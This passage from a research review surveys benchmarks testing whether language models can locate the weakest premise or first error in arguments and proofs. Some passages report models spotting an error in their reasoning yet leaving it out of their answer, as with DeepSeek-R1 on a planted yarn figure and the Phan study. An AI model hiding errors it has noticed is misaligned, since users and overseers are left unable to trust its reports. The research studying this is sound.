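The ranking model put an attacked premise first in 50.6% of posts, against 48.7% when the researchers reran the earlier classifier. On A@3 the scores were 78.6% and 77.7%. Both differences are statistically significant but small. If commenters mostly attacked the premises that matter most to the conclusion, showing the model the conclusion should have helped more. The small gain suggests that commenters often attack other premises, although BERT may have used the conclusion poorly.

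Alshomary and colleagues probably swapped two of their baseline figures. They report 42.5% for random choice and 35.0% for ranking by length, but they also write that they reproduced the earlier baselines almost exactly, and Jo and colleagues had 35.9% for random order and 42.9% for length. The Alshomary model therefore probably beats chance by about 15 points, rather than the eight implied by the reported figures.

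### Attackable is not the same as doubtful

The reasons commenters give for their attacks show how much the label differs from weighted doubt. Jo and colleagues sorted 156 attacks by reason. In the largest group, 19% of the attacks, the commenter accepted the sentence as true but denied that it supported the main claim. In smaller groups totaling 35%, the commenter objected that the sentence had exceptions or overlooked cases that pointed the other way. Commenters called the sentence false in only 12% of the attacks and complained that it had no evidence in 6%. A true but irrelevant premise has a weighted doubt of about zero, yet it gets the same label as a false premise that the whole argument depends on.

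Suppose the supporter of the minibuses posts the case on the forum, adding the sentence "Nobody takes the bus after six" and a sarcastic remark about the council. The sarcasm may well attract more replies than P3. A single passenger would refute the sentence about evening buses, but the argument would work just as well if it said "hardly anybody". Readers may also quote whatever comes near the top of the post because they stop reading or want to reply quickly. Jo and colleagues did not include position among their features, so the size of this effect is unknown.

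A sentence that nobody quoted may still be weak. Disputing P3 takes some knowledge of transport costs, and commenters are more likely to leave it alone if the supporter cites a report for it. A weak premise is also less likely to be quoted if the post has two comments than if it has forty. No commenter can quote P5, because the supporter never wrote it down.

An example from Alshomary and colleagues shows that a model trained on readers' objections can pick a sentence other than the argument's weakest premise. In a post arguing that there is nothing wrong with income inequality, their model picked as weakest the sentence in which the poster denies being entitled to money that the rich spent years accumulating. The post also asserts that billionaires "worked hard to earn their money", which many readers would doubt at least as much and which is easier to investigate.

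Two checks would help separate doubtful sentences from those that are easy to attack. Designers could sort the attacks by reason and keep only those that dispute the truth of a premise the conclusion needs, labeling attacks on an inference separately. They could also ask people who haven't seen the comments to rate sentences from the same posts, some quoted by commenters and some not, on how likely they are to be true and how central they are to the argument. The quoted and unquoted sentences should be similar in length and position. If the quoted ones don't have more doubt, weighted by centrality, the label is measuring something other than the weakness of a premise.

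A fact-checker could determine whether quoted factual sentences are false more often than unquoted ones. To test whether provocative wording draws attacks, designers could rewrite a sentence in neutral language without changing its content and ask new readers which sentence they would attack. If the new readers pick a different one, the original wording probably drew the attack.

A delta is better evidence that a premise is weak than a quotation alone, because the poster has conceded something. But whether a comment wins a delta also depends on how well the commenter argued and how stubborn the poster was. When a winning comment quotes three sentences, all three count as successfully attacked, even if only one objection changed the poster's mind. ChangeMyView labels are therefore best for testing whether a model can predict what readers will object to. They could also provide candidates for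 a test of the weakest premise, if someone then judges them independently.

### Questions from law-school admission tests

The Law School Admission Test (LSAT) is a more controlled source of labels. Each logical reasoning item has a short passage, a question and five answer options. One item in LawHub's *Logical Reasoning Sample Questions 7 – 10* is about a lake in western Asia that formed about two million years ago and lasted half a million years. Researchers found bones of an early human ancestor in sediment from the lake bottom. The passage's conclusion is that human ancestors lived in the area between two million and one and a half million years ago. Test-takers must choose the assumption that the argument requires.

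The correct answer is that the bones were already in the sediment by the time the lake dried up. If the opposite were true and the bones got there later, the person may have lived later too, and the argument fails. Another option is that the lake was deep enough for a person to drown in. The argument doesn't need this assumption, because the bones could have reached the bottom of a shallower lake in some other way.

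A *necessary* assumption like this is more useful for finding a weak point than a *sufficient* one, because the argument fails if a necessary assumption is false. A sufficient assumption, such as Brun and Betz's "logical minimum", makes the argument valid when added to it.

Other questions ask which fact, *if true*, would most weaken an argument. For the bus argument, the right option might be that minibus drivers in similar towns carry a third as many passengers per hour. A wrong option might be that some residents dislike the colour of the minibuses.

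Neither type of question requires the candidate to judge how likely a claim is. The candidate must accept any new fact introduced with "if true", and a necessary assumption can be almost certain. These questions therefore come closer to testing centrality than weighted doubt. A model could answer all of them correctly and still be bad at judging whether P2 is more doubtful than P3.

*ReClor* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) contains 6,138 questions, mostly from the LSAT and the GMAT, a similar exam for business schools. In the test set, 11.4% of the questions ask for a necessary assumption, 11.3% for something that weakens the argument and 11.7% for a flaw in its reasoning. The other two thirds cover tasks such as finding the main point or explaining a surprising fact, so a model's overall score is only weak evidence of how well it finds an argument's weakest premise.

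Multiple choice also gives away part of the answer. In the lake question, the hard part for a reader without options would be thinking of the date of the bones at all, but the options mention it, so the candidate only has to recognise that it matters. The instructions also ask for the "best" answer and warn that more than one option could conceivably be right, so the label shows only that an option is better than the other four, and a more serious assumption could be missing from the list.

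The wording of the answer options can reveal which one is right. Yu and colleagues trained five small language models on the options alone, without the passage or the question. The models got 42% to 43% of the test questions right, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. For 440 of the 1,000 test questions, at least one model found the right answer in all four of its training runs. Given the full questions, the models scored about 75% on these 440 and only about 30% on the rest. Graduate students scored 57% on the 440 and 67% on the rest.

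Current models are far better than those of 2020. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight models on an official LSAT from April 2025, too recent to be in their training data. On its 50 logical reasoning questions, the six larger models scored between 92% and 100%, and two small ones scored 46% and 54%. Changing the order of the options made no significant difference, so the larger models were not relying on an option's position. GPT-5 lost six points on these questions and Claude Opus 4 lost ten when extended reasoning was switched off.

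Ku does not give separate scores for assumption and weakening questions, but they must be high. GPT-5 answered 99.1% of 633 logical reasoning questions from older tests correctly, so it made about six errors. If these tests have the same mix of questions as ReClor, about 144 of the 633 ask for a necessary assumption or a weakening fact. Even if all six errors were among those 144, GPT-5 would have got about 96% of them right. Some of the older questions may have been in its training data, but its score on the new test was almost as high.

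The exam in its usual form is therefore too easy to distinguish between strong models. Designers could make it harder by removing the options and asking the model to write the missing assumption. This would probably lower scores, as it did for GPT-4o when Gemechu and colleagues asked it to write missing statements instead of choosing them. Designers could also remove the passage from each question to see how often models can pick the right answer from the options alone.

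A test can also grade the model's reasons. In a pilot study, Ku scored a small model's written reasoning, giving one point for each option the model judged correctly and another if its reason matched the official explanation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score averaged 0.89 when the final answer was right and 0.47 when it was wrong, so a right answer was good but imperfect evidence of right reasons.

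### Newer benchmarks and critical questions

*ArgBench*, from April 2026, is the broadest recent comparison of models on tasks about arguments, combining 46 tasks from 33 earlier datasets. It uses ChangeMyView for tasks such as detecting personal attacks, but leaves out predicting which sentences readers attack, so it has no newer score to compare with the BERT scores of 2020 and 2021.

The most relevant task in the benchmark is warrant identification, in which a model chooses which of two unstated assumptions connects a reason to a claim. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.91 out of 1 on this task after seeing a few examples. It scored 0.51 when it had to assign a faulty argument to one of 13 types of fallacy, and below 0.1 when it had to find and name fallacies in election debates. The debate score is low partly because the model had to mark exactly the same stretch of text as the annotators. Still,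 the scores fit the pattern in the exam results, where models do much better when someone has already narrowed down the possible answers.

GPT-4.1 had the highest average score of the eleven models on the benchmark, 0.63. Its lowest score was 0.48, for judging the quality of arguments. Some errors had little to do with argumentation. For example, when asked whether one argument was better or worse than another, Mistral-22B answered "better" in 89% of cases. All eleven models are well behind the best current ones, so the scores are a poor guide to what a model can do now.

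A *critical question* is one whose answer could undermine an argument. Writing one is closer to finding a weak premise than picking a multiple-choice option is. The philosopher Douglas Walton and colleagues matched such questions to common types of argument. For example, if someone argues that sunscreen is unnecessary in May because Dr Smith says so, a reader should ask whether Dr Smith is an expert on skin and whether other experts agree. P2 of the bus argument makes a causal claim, so the matching question is whether something else, such as higher fares, could explain the fall in ridership.

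Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025), in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, collected 220 texts from debates and online discussions, and almost 5,000 questions about them. Annotators labelled a question useful if its answer could challenge one of the arguments in the text, and rejected questions that were too general or missed the point. Eleven models then each wrote three questions for each of 34 of the texts. On average, 57% of the questions from the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were useful, compared with 42% for the worst. These scores are probably slightly too low, because the automatic scoring counted a question as not useful if it found no match among the labelled ones.

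These models are also old, and a "useful" question need not concern the weakest premise. A question about P1 could count as useful even though the town can answer it from its ticket records. But one result is directly relevant to finding the weakest premise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's questions often followed the same formula, a request for the evidence behind a certain claim. Qwen2.5-VL models used similar formulas but produced fewer useful questions, and the researchers attribute Claude's advantage to better choices of which claim to question.

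Automatic scoring is difficult here too. When Calvo Figueras and Agerri asked models to label questions as useful, unhelpful or invalid, the models' agreement with people was at most 0.1, close to chance, compared with 0.54 between the two human annotators. Models did better when they only had to match a new question to one that people had already labelled. For a test of the weakest premise, it may therefore be better to prepare a list of acceptable objections in advance than to ask a model whether an objection seems good.

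More recent systems use critical questions to help students improve their essays. The prompt in *Prober.ai* (2026) tells the model to look for weaknesses such as causal leaps and overgeneralisation, and to rank the top two or three before it writes any questions. The student never sees this ranking, but designers could compare it with independent labels if they asked the model to print it. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) describes a tutor that generates a pool of questions, some about specific weak points in the essay, and then uses a separate prompt to select one. That prompt gives priority to questions about a diagnosed weakness, then to questions the student can answer without outside research. The tutor could therefore pass over a question about the cost figures behind P3 and select one about a smaller problem. This is reasonable in a tutor, but it makes the selected question an unreliable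 label for the weakest premise.

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) applies critical questions to models' own moral arguments. The researchers identify each argument's type, ask the critical questions for that type and score the replies. Because the type determines the questions, the examiner cannot choose only the easy ones. Designers could likewise write one critical question for every premise and inference on their list, then ask the model which answer would most change its confidence in the conclusion.

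## Using arguments whose errors are known

Test designers can get more reliable labels from arguments that contain a definite error in a known place, because neither a quotation on ChangeMyView nor an LSAT answer key shows that a premise is mistaken. They can obtain such arguments in several ways.

Test designers can ask experts to mark the errors in solutions that people or models wrote. These errors are natural, but the designers cannot choose where they fall or how hard they are to spot, and the experts may disagree about them. Designers can instead plant an error in a sound argument. They then know where the error is and can compare the flawed version with the original, but the error may stand out from the surrounding text or be one that nobody would make in practice. A program can also generate arguments from formal rules and compute which conclusions hold. This gives very reliable labels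 and unlimited new arguments, but the arguments read like logic puzzles, and nobody would find them persuasive.

### Errors that experts mark

Recchia and colleagues combined expert marking with planted errors in *FindTheFlaws*, which consists of five datasets:

- *Adversarial MedQA* has 319 medical exam questions with GPT-4's answers, selected so that 80% of the answers were wrong. Two clinicians assessed each answer without seeing the answer key.
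- *CELS* has 452 arguments about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language with a strict grammar. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote them on instructions to defend opposite answers to each question. Two or three experts checked every sentence.
- *Modified TheoremQA* has 95 questions, mostly in mathematics and science. GPT-4 inserted an error into an expert's solution to each, and the researchers checked and revised the results.
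- *GPQA Diamond Plus* has 191 graduate-level science questions. GPT-4 drafted a deceptive solution to each, and experts reworked most of the drafts to make the errors harder to notice.
- *Python650* has 648 programming problems. About half come with a program in which GPT-4 planted a bug. Two programmers per problem checked GPT-4's arguments for and against the program.

Even with definite questions, the experts often disagreed. In CELS, about 18% of the sentences drew an objection from only one expert, and the researchers left those sentences out of the scores. For 97 of the medical questions, neither clinician chose the answer in the key. Expectations may also have influenced the labels. Partway through the medical work, the researchers told the clinicians that the model did badly on these questions. One clinician, who assessed all 319 answers, agreed with the model 69% of the time before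 this and 58% afterwards. The later questions were different, and the other clinicians showed no such change, but it would be safer not to tell annotators how many errors to expect.

The researchers then asked five models from 2024 and early 2025 to give a verdict on each item and name any error. Another model judged whether the named error matched the experts' description. The table shows the percentage of flawed items for which the errors matched, both for the best model and for human experts who did the same task.

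| Dataset | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | 66.2 (o3-mini) | 34.4 |
| CELS, law | 81.9 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 58.7 |
| CELS, surgery | 81.9 (o3-mini) | 84.6 |
| CELS, Lojban | 71.5 (o3-mini) | 86.7 |
| Python650, all faulty arguments | 60.6 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 59.6 |
| Python650, right verdict for a wrong reason | 23.6 (o3-mini) | 26.4 |

The clinicians' low score on the medical questions probably reflects disagreement among clinicians more than a lack of skill, since the two who assessed each question chose the same answer only 61% of the time. In Lojban, where a grammar settles most questions, the expert scored well above every model. The last row covers arguments that reach the right conclusion about whether a program works but give faulty reasons. Neither models nor programmers reliably found the flaws that another programmer had marked in these arguments.

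The other two datasets had no human scores, so the researchers instead showed a model both the sound and the flawed solution and asked where the first error was. Its answer matched the label on 93% of the TheoremQA items but only 74% of the GPQA items. The best models without the sound solution scored 75% and 65%, respectively. A perfect score on GPQA Diamond Plus may therefore be unrealistic, because reasonable readers can disagree about which misleading step is the first to count as an error.

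A model's verdicts were a poor guide to its ability to name the error. On GPQA Diamond Plus, GPT-4o gave the right verdict on 70% of solutions but named the error in 41% of the flawed ones, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the right verdict on 75% and named the error in 65%. The models' ranking also varied by subject: o3-mini did best on Lojban but named only 46% of the errors in the legal arguments, far behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

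### Finding the first error

Once a chain of reasoning contains an error, it can be hard to say which later steps are also wrong, because some follow correctly from a false claim. Many tests therefore ask only for the first wrong step.

Tyen and colleagues built BIG-Bench Mistake, an early dataset of this kind, from a language model's step-by-step reasoning. They found that models were poor at locating errors but could correct them once told where they were, according to *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026). Samanta and colleagues found that models were better at finding the first error in their own reasoning if they had written it one complete thought at a time instead of as continuous text, and that larger models benefited more. This is another reason to number the premises when testing whether models can find the weakest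 one.

ProcessBench, from 2024, made the first-error task a standard benchmark for mathematics. It covers problems from school arithmetic to olympiads, and people labelled the first error in each solution. The model replies with the number of the first wrong step, or with −1 if it thinks there is none. The score is

score = 2ab / (a + b)

where *a* is the share of sound solutions that the model passes and *b* is the share of flawed solutions in which it names the right step. A model that always answers "no error" has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. The ordinary average of the two would be 0.50, but this score is 0, so a model has to do well on both kinds of solution.

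Some models did well on ProcessBench by 2025, so Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a harder test, *Hard2Verify*. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions, mostly proofs, to 80 problems from recent mathematics competitions, and kept 200 of the solutions. Mathematicians then labelled all 1,860 steps, which took over 500 hours including three rounds of review. They marked 780 steps as wrong because they contained a mistake, depended on an earlier mistake or lacked sufficient justification.

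*Hard2Verify* tested 29 models as verifiers. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to score individual steps of reasoning, fell from 78.3 out of 100 on ProcessBench to 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5. Its ordinary average across sound and flawed solutions was 49.4, which means it passed about 98% of the sound solutions and found the first error in only about 1% of the flawed ones. Weaker verifiers generally marked almost every step as correct.

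The two benchmarks differ in the type of problem as well as in difficulty. Most ProcessBench problems have a short final answer, while 78.5% of the *Hard2Verify* solutions are open-ended. Models like the Qwen verifier learn to estimate whether a step could lead to a correct final answer, which is less useful for a proof. The stricter rule on justification probably contributed too. In one proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one value. The human annotators rejected the step, but Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong verifier, accepted it without mentioning the gap.

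GPT-5 was the best verifier. It averaged 89.7% across sound and flawed solutions when it only had to judge whether each was sound, and 70.6% when it also had to name the first error. Its score on the first-error task rose from 69.7 to 75.7 when Pandit and colleagues had it label every step and took the first one it marked as wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained ten points with this method, but Seed-OSS-36B lost almost twelve. Designers who want to ask about every premise before asking for the weakest should therefore test each model with and without the extra questions.

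Giving a model more time to reason also helped. gpt-oss-120B's score for labelling all the steps rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. Taking a majority vote over many quick attempts barely helped the smaller gpt-oss-20B.

### Proof checking in 2026

Later work has used newer models and proofs closer to real research. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite each proof as small blocks, each with its own premises, conclusion and justification, and then check the blocks one at a time. On *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5.4 mini found about 90% of all wrong steps over eight attempts, with or without the rewriting, but it wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof with the rewriting. The 90% figure is not comparable with GPT-5's score, because it is a share of all wrong steps and a step counts as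 found if any of the eight attempts flagged it.

The same model did worse on 100 mathematics papers whose authors later disclosed an error. Even after eight attempts, it missed about 40% of the 109 known errors. It also flagged several other places per paper, but some may be real errors that the authors never mentioned.

Barkallah and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 on 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, in which expert referees had found 24 errors. To get credit, the model had to correctly identify where an error was and why it was an error. It found 54% of the errors in one attempt with the ordinary proof and 66% with the rewriting. In both cases, about three quarters of its objections matched a referee's. The researchers had dropped proofs on which the referees disagreed, which makes the labels more trustworthy but removes the cases most like a contested argument.

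In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether models could tell sound proofs from flawed ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, averaging 87.7% across the two kinds. The wording of the prompt strongly affected the results. A prompt demanding strict step-by-step grading cut GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27%, mostly because the model rejected sound proofs.

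The researchers read cases where a model had accepted a flawed proof and found that it had sometimes supplied the missing justification itself. This could happen with everyday arguments too. A model with some information about transport could supply reasons why minibuses might be cheaper and overlook that the supporter gave none. In one prompt, the researchers used this tendency by telling the model to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was substantial.

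That prompt was one of 12 that the researchers developed to make gpt-oss-120B find the right errors in 140 flawed proofs. For 137 of the proofs, at least one prompt led the model to the right error, while the strictest prompt did so for only 108. These figures probably overstate how well the prompts work, because the researchers tuned them on the same proofs and relied on GPT-5 Mini to label the errors, checking only 15 of its labels themselves. On sound proofs, the prompts produced false alarms up to 37% of the time.

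Models have improved quickly since these tests, so the scores are better evidence about which kinds of error are hard than about what the best models can do now.

### Planting a false premise

In the proof tests, the model knows that its job is to look for errors. A person who asks whether the council should buy minibuses may not think to ask for the weakest premise. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, measured how much this matters. Their Premise Critique Benchmark consists of 1,200 mathematics problems with four types of planted error:

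- *Contradictory premise:* a new statement conflicts directly with an existing one. For example, a problem says that 10% of a library's books are in German and later that 20% are.
- *Contradictory inference:* a new statement conflicts with what follows from several others.
- *Flawed solution to complete:* the model receives a partial solution containing an error and has to finish it.
- *Distracting question:* a flawed solution precedes a question about something else.

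Each problem comes in a sound version, a flawed version and a flawed version with an instruction to check the premises for errors. Without the instruction, the best of 15 models, DeepSeek-V3, pointed out the error in 40.5% of the flawed problems. With the instruction, its rate rose to 68.8%, while GPT-4o's rose from 11.0% to 57.4% and o4-mini's from 4.0% to 74.2%. Models were best at noticing direct contradictions and worst at noticing errors in a solution they had to complete.

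Some models identify the error in their reasoning but do not report it in their answer. In one problem, Mariah uses a quarter of a 364-yard skein of yarn, which is 91 yards, but a planted statement says she used 182. DeepSeek-R1 returned to this conflict repeatedly in its reasoning, then ignored the fraction and gave a total based on 182 yards without mentioning the conflict. Newer models did better on Yang and Wang's mechanics problems, where their replies at least stated the flaw.

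A test of the weakest premise should therefore include some questions that ask only for advice on the conclusion, and score them separately. It should also present sound arguments with an instruction to look for errors. The Premise Critique Benchmark doesn't do this, so part of the increase in criticism under that instruction could come from models criticizing any argument more, sound or not.

Planting can also change how a model behaves. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted simple errors such as "3 + 4 = 6" into models' own reasoning on school mathematics problems. In 55% to 78% of cases, three DeepSeek-R1 models gave the right final answer even though the error and its consequences remained uncorrected in their reasoning. Without planted errors, wrong reasoning led to a right answer in less than 2% of cases. Phan and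 colleagues take this as a sign that the models detect the error internally without mentioning it in their reasoning. A right final answer after a planted error does not show that the model can report where the error is.

### Letting a program compute the answer

Another disadvantage of using mathematical proofs as a model for everyday arguments is that a valid proof stays valid whatever else we learn. The bus argument is *defeasible*, meaning that a new reason can make us withdraw its conclusion even if we still accept its premises. We might reject the case for the minibuses after learning that passengers must book a day ahead, then accept it again after learning that the council has dropped that rule.

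*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of reasoning with arguments generated by a program. The generator creates premises, rules of inference, conflicts between claims, and a ranking of the premises and rules by strength. It then works out which attacks succeed and which conclusions survive. A separately written program gave the same answers in all 11,400 cases the researchers checked, so there is very little doubt about the generator's labels.

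The 1,440 test items cover 12 tasks. The task closest to finding a weak premise is defeat diagnosis, in which the model receives a defeated conclusion and must say where its support fails and which attacks are responsible. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest overall of the 18 models, completely solving 82.4% of all items but only 57.5% of the defeat diagnosis items. Its partial-credit score on that task was 93.6 out of 100, so it usually got most of the diagnosis right. The study included no Claude models and none of OpenAI's proprietary GPT models.

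The answer to such an item also depends on the rule for settling conflicts between arguments. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 92.9% of the items that used the last-link rule and 71.8% of those that used the weakest-link rule. The program generated the two sets separately, so the items may differ in other ways. A high score under the weakest-link rule does not mean a model can find the most doubtful premise.

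Deveci and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on new items from the same program. Its success rate rose from 24% to 80% on tasks that involve changing an argument, such as adding a counter-argument, but only from 16% to 27% on tasks that involve analysing one, including defeat diagnosis. Learning to build a successful attack apparently did little to teach the model where an existing argument fails, so a model's skill at writing counter-arguments may not show that it can locate weaknesses.

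### Where an error starts and where it shows

All these tests need a rule for which step to blame, and the obvious choice can be wrong. Suppose an ordinary bus costs £60 an hour to run and carries 15 passengers an hour, while a minibus costs £30 an hour and carries 5. The supporter reasons as follows:

1. A minibus costs half as much per hour as a bus.
2. So it costs half as much per passenger.
3. A bus costs £60 ÷ 15 = £4 per passenger.
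4. So a minibus costs £2 per passenger.
5. With 5 passengers an hour, a minibus therefore costs £10 an hour.

The error is in step 2, which doesn't account for a minibus carrying only a third as many passengers. The true cost is £6 per passenger. Step 4 follows correctly from steps 2 and 3, and step 5 follows correctly from step 4. But readers are most likely to notice a problem at step 5, because it contradicts the stated cost of £30 an hour. In a first-error test, a model that answers "step 5" gets no credit, even though the contradiction there is real.

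Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, call these two places the error's exposure and its origin. They argue that a verifier that reads forward and stops at the first step it rejects may find the exposure and miss the origin. Their method checks whether each step follows from what came before and whether it can support the next step. It then has a model repair each suspect step to see whether the inconsistency disappears. In the example, changing step 5 to £30 an hour would leave it in conflict with step 4. Correcting step 2 would change the later figures to £6 per passenger and £30 an hour and remove the contradiction.

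The results fit this explanation but do not show how common the problem is. On arithmetic problems of adjustable length, the method scored 98% on the shortest chains, against 99% for a forward-only verifier, and 57% on the longest, against 47%. On medical reasoning, one model using the method located the error in 40% of flawed chains, against 28% for the forward-only verifier. But it also passed fewer of the sound chains, 71% against 82%, so part of its gain may come from a greater tendency to flag errors in any chain.

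The same distinction matters for persuasive arguments. If P3 is false because the supporter assumed that every minibus would run full, a reader may object to P3 even though the error comes from that assumption. The council would learn more from a model that named the assumption. Designers should list such assumptions separately and decide in advance whether a reply that names only P3 gets partial credit.

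### From a first error to a weakest premise

A first error is a definite mistake, but the weakest premise of a contested argument may well be true. In the invented figures for the bus argument, P3 is the weakest of the stated premises but has a probability of 0.75, so a model that called it false would be overconfident. A model can learn to spot contradictions and bad arithmetic without having to decide which of several plausible claims is the least certain.

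The order of the steps also matters in a first-error test, but not in a search for the weakest premise. If P2 and P3 were both false, the correct answer in a first-error test would be P2, because it comes earlier. P3 would still be the better answer for the council, because the conclusion loses more support without it. The correct answer for a sound proof is "no error", but an argument whose premises are all fairly probable can still have one that deserves more doubt than the others.

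The unsupported steps in *Hard2Verify* are the closest match to a weak premise, because such a step can be true and still count against the proof. P3 is also unsupported, because the supporter gives no figures for it. A good score on proofs would still be limited evidence that a model can find the weakest premise of an argument on public policy. In *FindTheFlaws*, o3-mini's results varied widely between subjects, and its worst result on CELS was in law, probably the closest of the three subjects to ordinary debate. A poor score on proofs would not be conclusive either, because the model may lack the mathematics.

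Designers could bring the two tasks closer by planting a doubt instead of an error, but the doubt would have to be large enough. If they added an admission that some of the town's ticket records are missing, P1's probability might fall from 0.95 to 0.80. With its centrality of 0.70, its weighted doubt would rise from 0.035 to 0.14. That is still well below P3's 0.2375, so an answer key that listed P1 would be wrong, and a model that correctly answered P3 would lose a point. The designers would need to have people rate every premise again after the change. They could then also check whether the model's doubt about P1 had risen, even if its choice of the weakest premise stayed the same.

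## Having experts rate critiques where there is no answer key

Medical exams have answer keys, and a flawed proof has a first wrong step even if nobody finds it. People also often make persuasive arguments about questions with no answer key, such as whether humans have free will. Cooper and colleagues built a dataset for such questions by asking experts how much a given critique damages a given argument. It contains 951 rated critiques of 442 *positions*, their term for the texts being critiqued. Their paper dates from September 2025, but they didn't post it until July 2026, so the models in it are now old.

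### Judging arguments instead of conclusions

The project depends on the idea that an argument is easier to judge than the conclusion it supports. In one of the researchers' examples, Alice proposes utilitarianism, roughly the view that we should do whatever produces the most good overall. Bob could object that our moral intuitions seem to depend on more than consequences, or that the theory runs into trouble if the amounts of good are infinite. Readers who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that the objection about intuitions is more central to the theory, and that the one about infinity is harder to dispute. They can also agree that the objection about infinity hardly matters if Alice has limited her claim to finite cases.

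The researchers' general support for this idea is indirect. They note, for example, that philosophy textbooks mostly teach arguments, and that both sides of a debate consider many of these arguments important. They acknowledge an exception. If a position rests openly on the existence of God and the critique simply denies it, the rater has to take a side on whether God exists.

### What the experts rated

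The positions include 168 from books and 108 from magazines, blogs and online forums. Models wrote most of the text of another 68, and 41 come from volunteers' philosophy coursework. The researchers wrote the rest or adapted them from other datasets. The topics include ethics, politics, decision theory, the philosophy of mind and AI safety.

Models wrote 478 of the critiques. To find difficult ones, the researchers generated a large number, had their best model judges rate them, and selected from those the judges disagreed on most. They also added some that the judges had rated highly, whether or not the ratings were correct. The dataset therefore probably contains more critiques that models misjudge than a random sample would, so a model's error rate on it may overstate its error rate in ordinary use.

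Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and five other people rated between 25 and 211 each. A short position and critique took about 5 to 15 minutes, and some pairs took more than half an hour, according to an early release note, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*. Each rating consists of seven numbers from 0 to 1:

- *Centrality:* how much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
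- *Strength:* how far the critique succeeds in refuting those claims.
- *Correctness:* what proportion of the critique is true.
- *Clarity:* how well a careful reader can pin down what the critique means.
- *Dead weight:* how much of the critique contributes nothing to its case.
- *Single issue:* whether the critique sticks to one objection.
- *Overall:* how good the critique is, all things considered.

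The clarity rating is there partly because of obfuscated arguments, in which no one can say which step fails.

### Centrality, strength and their product

Strength is the fraction by which a critique should reduce the confidence of someone who had found the attacked claims convincing. Suppose a councillor is certain of P3, the claim that minibuses would carry the same passengers for less, and the critique about drivers' hours should lower that confidence to 0.60. The critique's strength is then 0.40. Multiplying this by P3's centrality of 0.95 gives 0.38, which means that the critique refutes 38% of the case for the minibuses.

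This product resembles weighted doubt, with the strength of the critique in place of the probability that the premise is false. But strength depends on what the critic wrote. The rubric gives little credit for calling a claim unjustified without giving a reason, unless the claim is obviously suspect. A critic that wrote only "P3 is unjustified" would get a low rating even if P3 were the weakest premise. A complaint that the position "does not justify its claims", without naming any of them, generally gets zero.

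The rubric also covers arguments with several independent supports. In its example, the position is that X and Y are independent, that each is 50% likely, and that either would make Z true. Z fails only if both fail, so its probability is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Refuting X alone would lower that to 0.50, a loss of one third, so the centrality of X is about one third. A critique that attacks both X and Y has a centrality of 1, because nothing would be left to support Z.

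The same figures show a problem with asking for a single premise. X and Y each have a weighted doubt of 0.50 × 1/3, or about 0.17. The probability that both are false is 0.25, and together they have a centrality of 1, so the pair has a weighted doubt of 0.25. The best answer is that the position relies on two claims that could easily both be false, and a model that may name only one of them cannot give that answer.

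Although raters record centrality and strength separately, Cooper and colleagues use only the product when they score models, because critics rarely specify exactly which claim they are attacking. For example, a critic might complain that approval voting, which lets people vote for as many candidates as they like, fails an "extremely important" criterion that is in fact unimportant. The product is low whichever claim the critic is attacking. If the target is the claim that approval voting meets every important criterion, the critique has high centrality but low strength. If the target is only the claim that it meets this particular criterion, the critique has low centrality but may have high strength.

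Ratings of a real critique in the dataset show the same trade-off. The critique objects that approval voting still forces people to vote strategically. Cooper gave it a centrality of 0.50 and a strength of 0.67, while another rater, Lukas Finnveden, gave it 0.34 and 0.94. Multiplying centrality by strength gives 0.34 for Cooper and 0.32 for Finnveden, and both gave the critique 0.35 overall.

Scoring only the product can hide errors in how a model assesses a premise. A model that treats P2 as very doubtful but unimportant could give a critique of P2 the same product as a model that treats P2 as fairly safe but essential, and the dataset cannot show which model is right about P2. A test with a numbered list of premises avoids much of this ambiguity because the target of each objection is fixed in advance.

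The rubric is also lenient towards critics that object to everything. Adding bad arguments to a good one normally leaves the product unchanged, although it lowers the correctness rating and may lower the overall rating. A reply that attacked all five premises of the bus argument could therefore keep the credit for its one good objection. A test of whether a model can find the weakest premise should make it choose one.

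### Blaming the wrong premise

The two critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument show how the ratings distinguish a critique that locates the flaw correctly from one that doesn't. The mistaken critique objects to the premise that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, while the correct one objects to the premise that all her beliefs are true. The table shows three experts' ratings of both critiques and Claude Opus 4's ratings of the mistaken one.

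| Rating | Mistaken critique, experts | Mistaken critique, Claude Opus 4 | Correct critique, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Strength | 0, 0, 0.10 | 0.9 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Correctness | 0.20, 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Overall | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95, 1, 1 |

Both critiques have a centrality of 1, because deriving a moral conclusion from facts fails if either premise is a moral claim. They differ in whether the premise they object to really is one. Somebody who thinks that nobody has any moral obligations can accept that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie has one, but not also that all her beliefs are true, because then Bertie would have the obligation.

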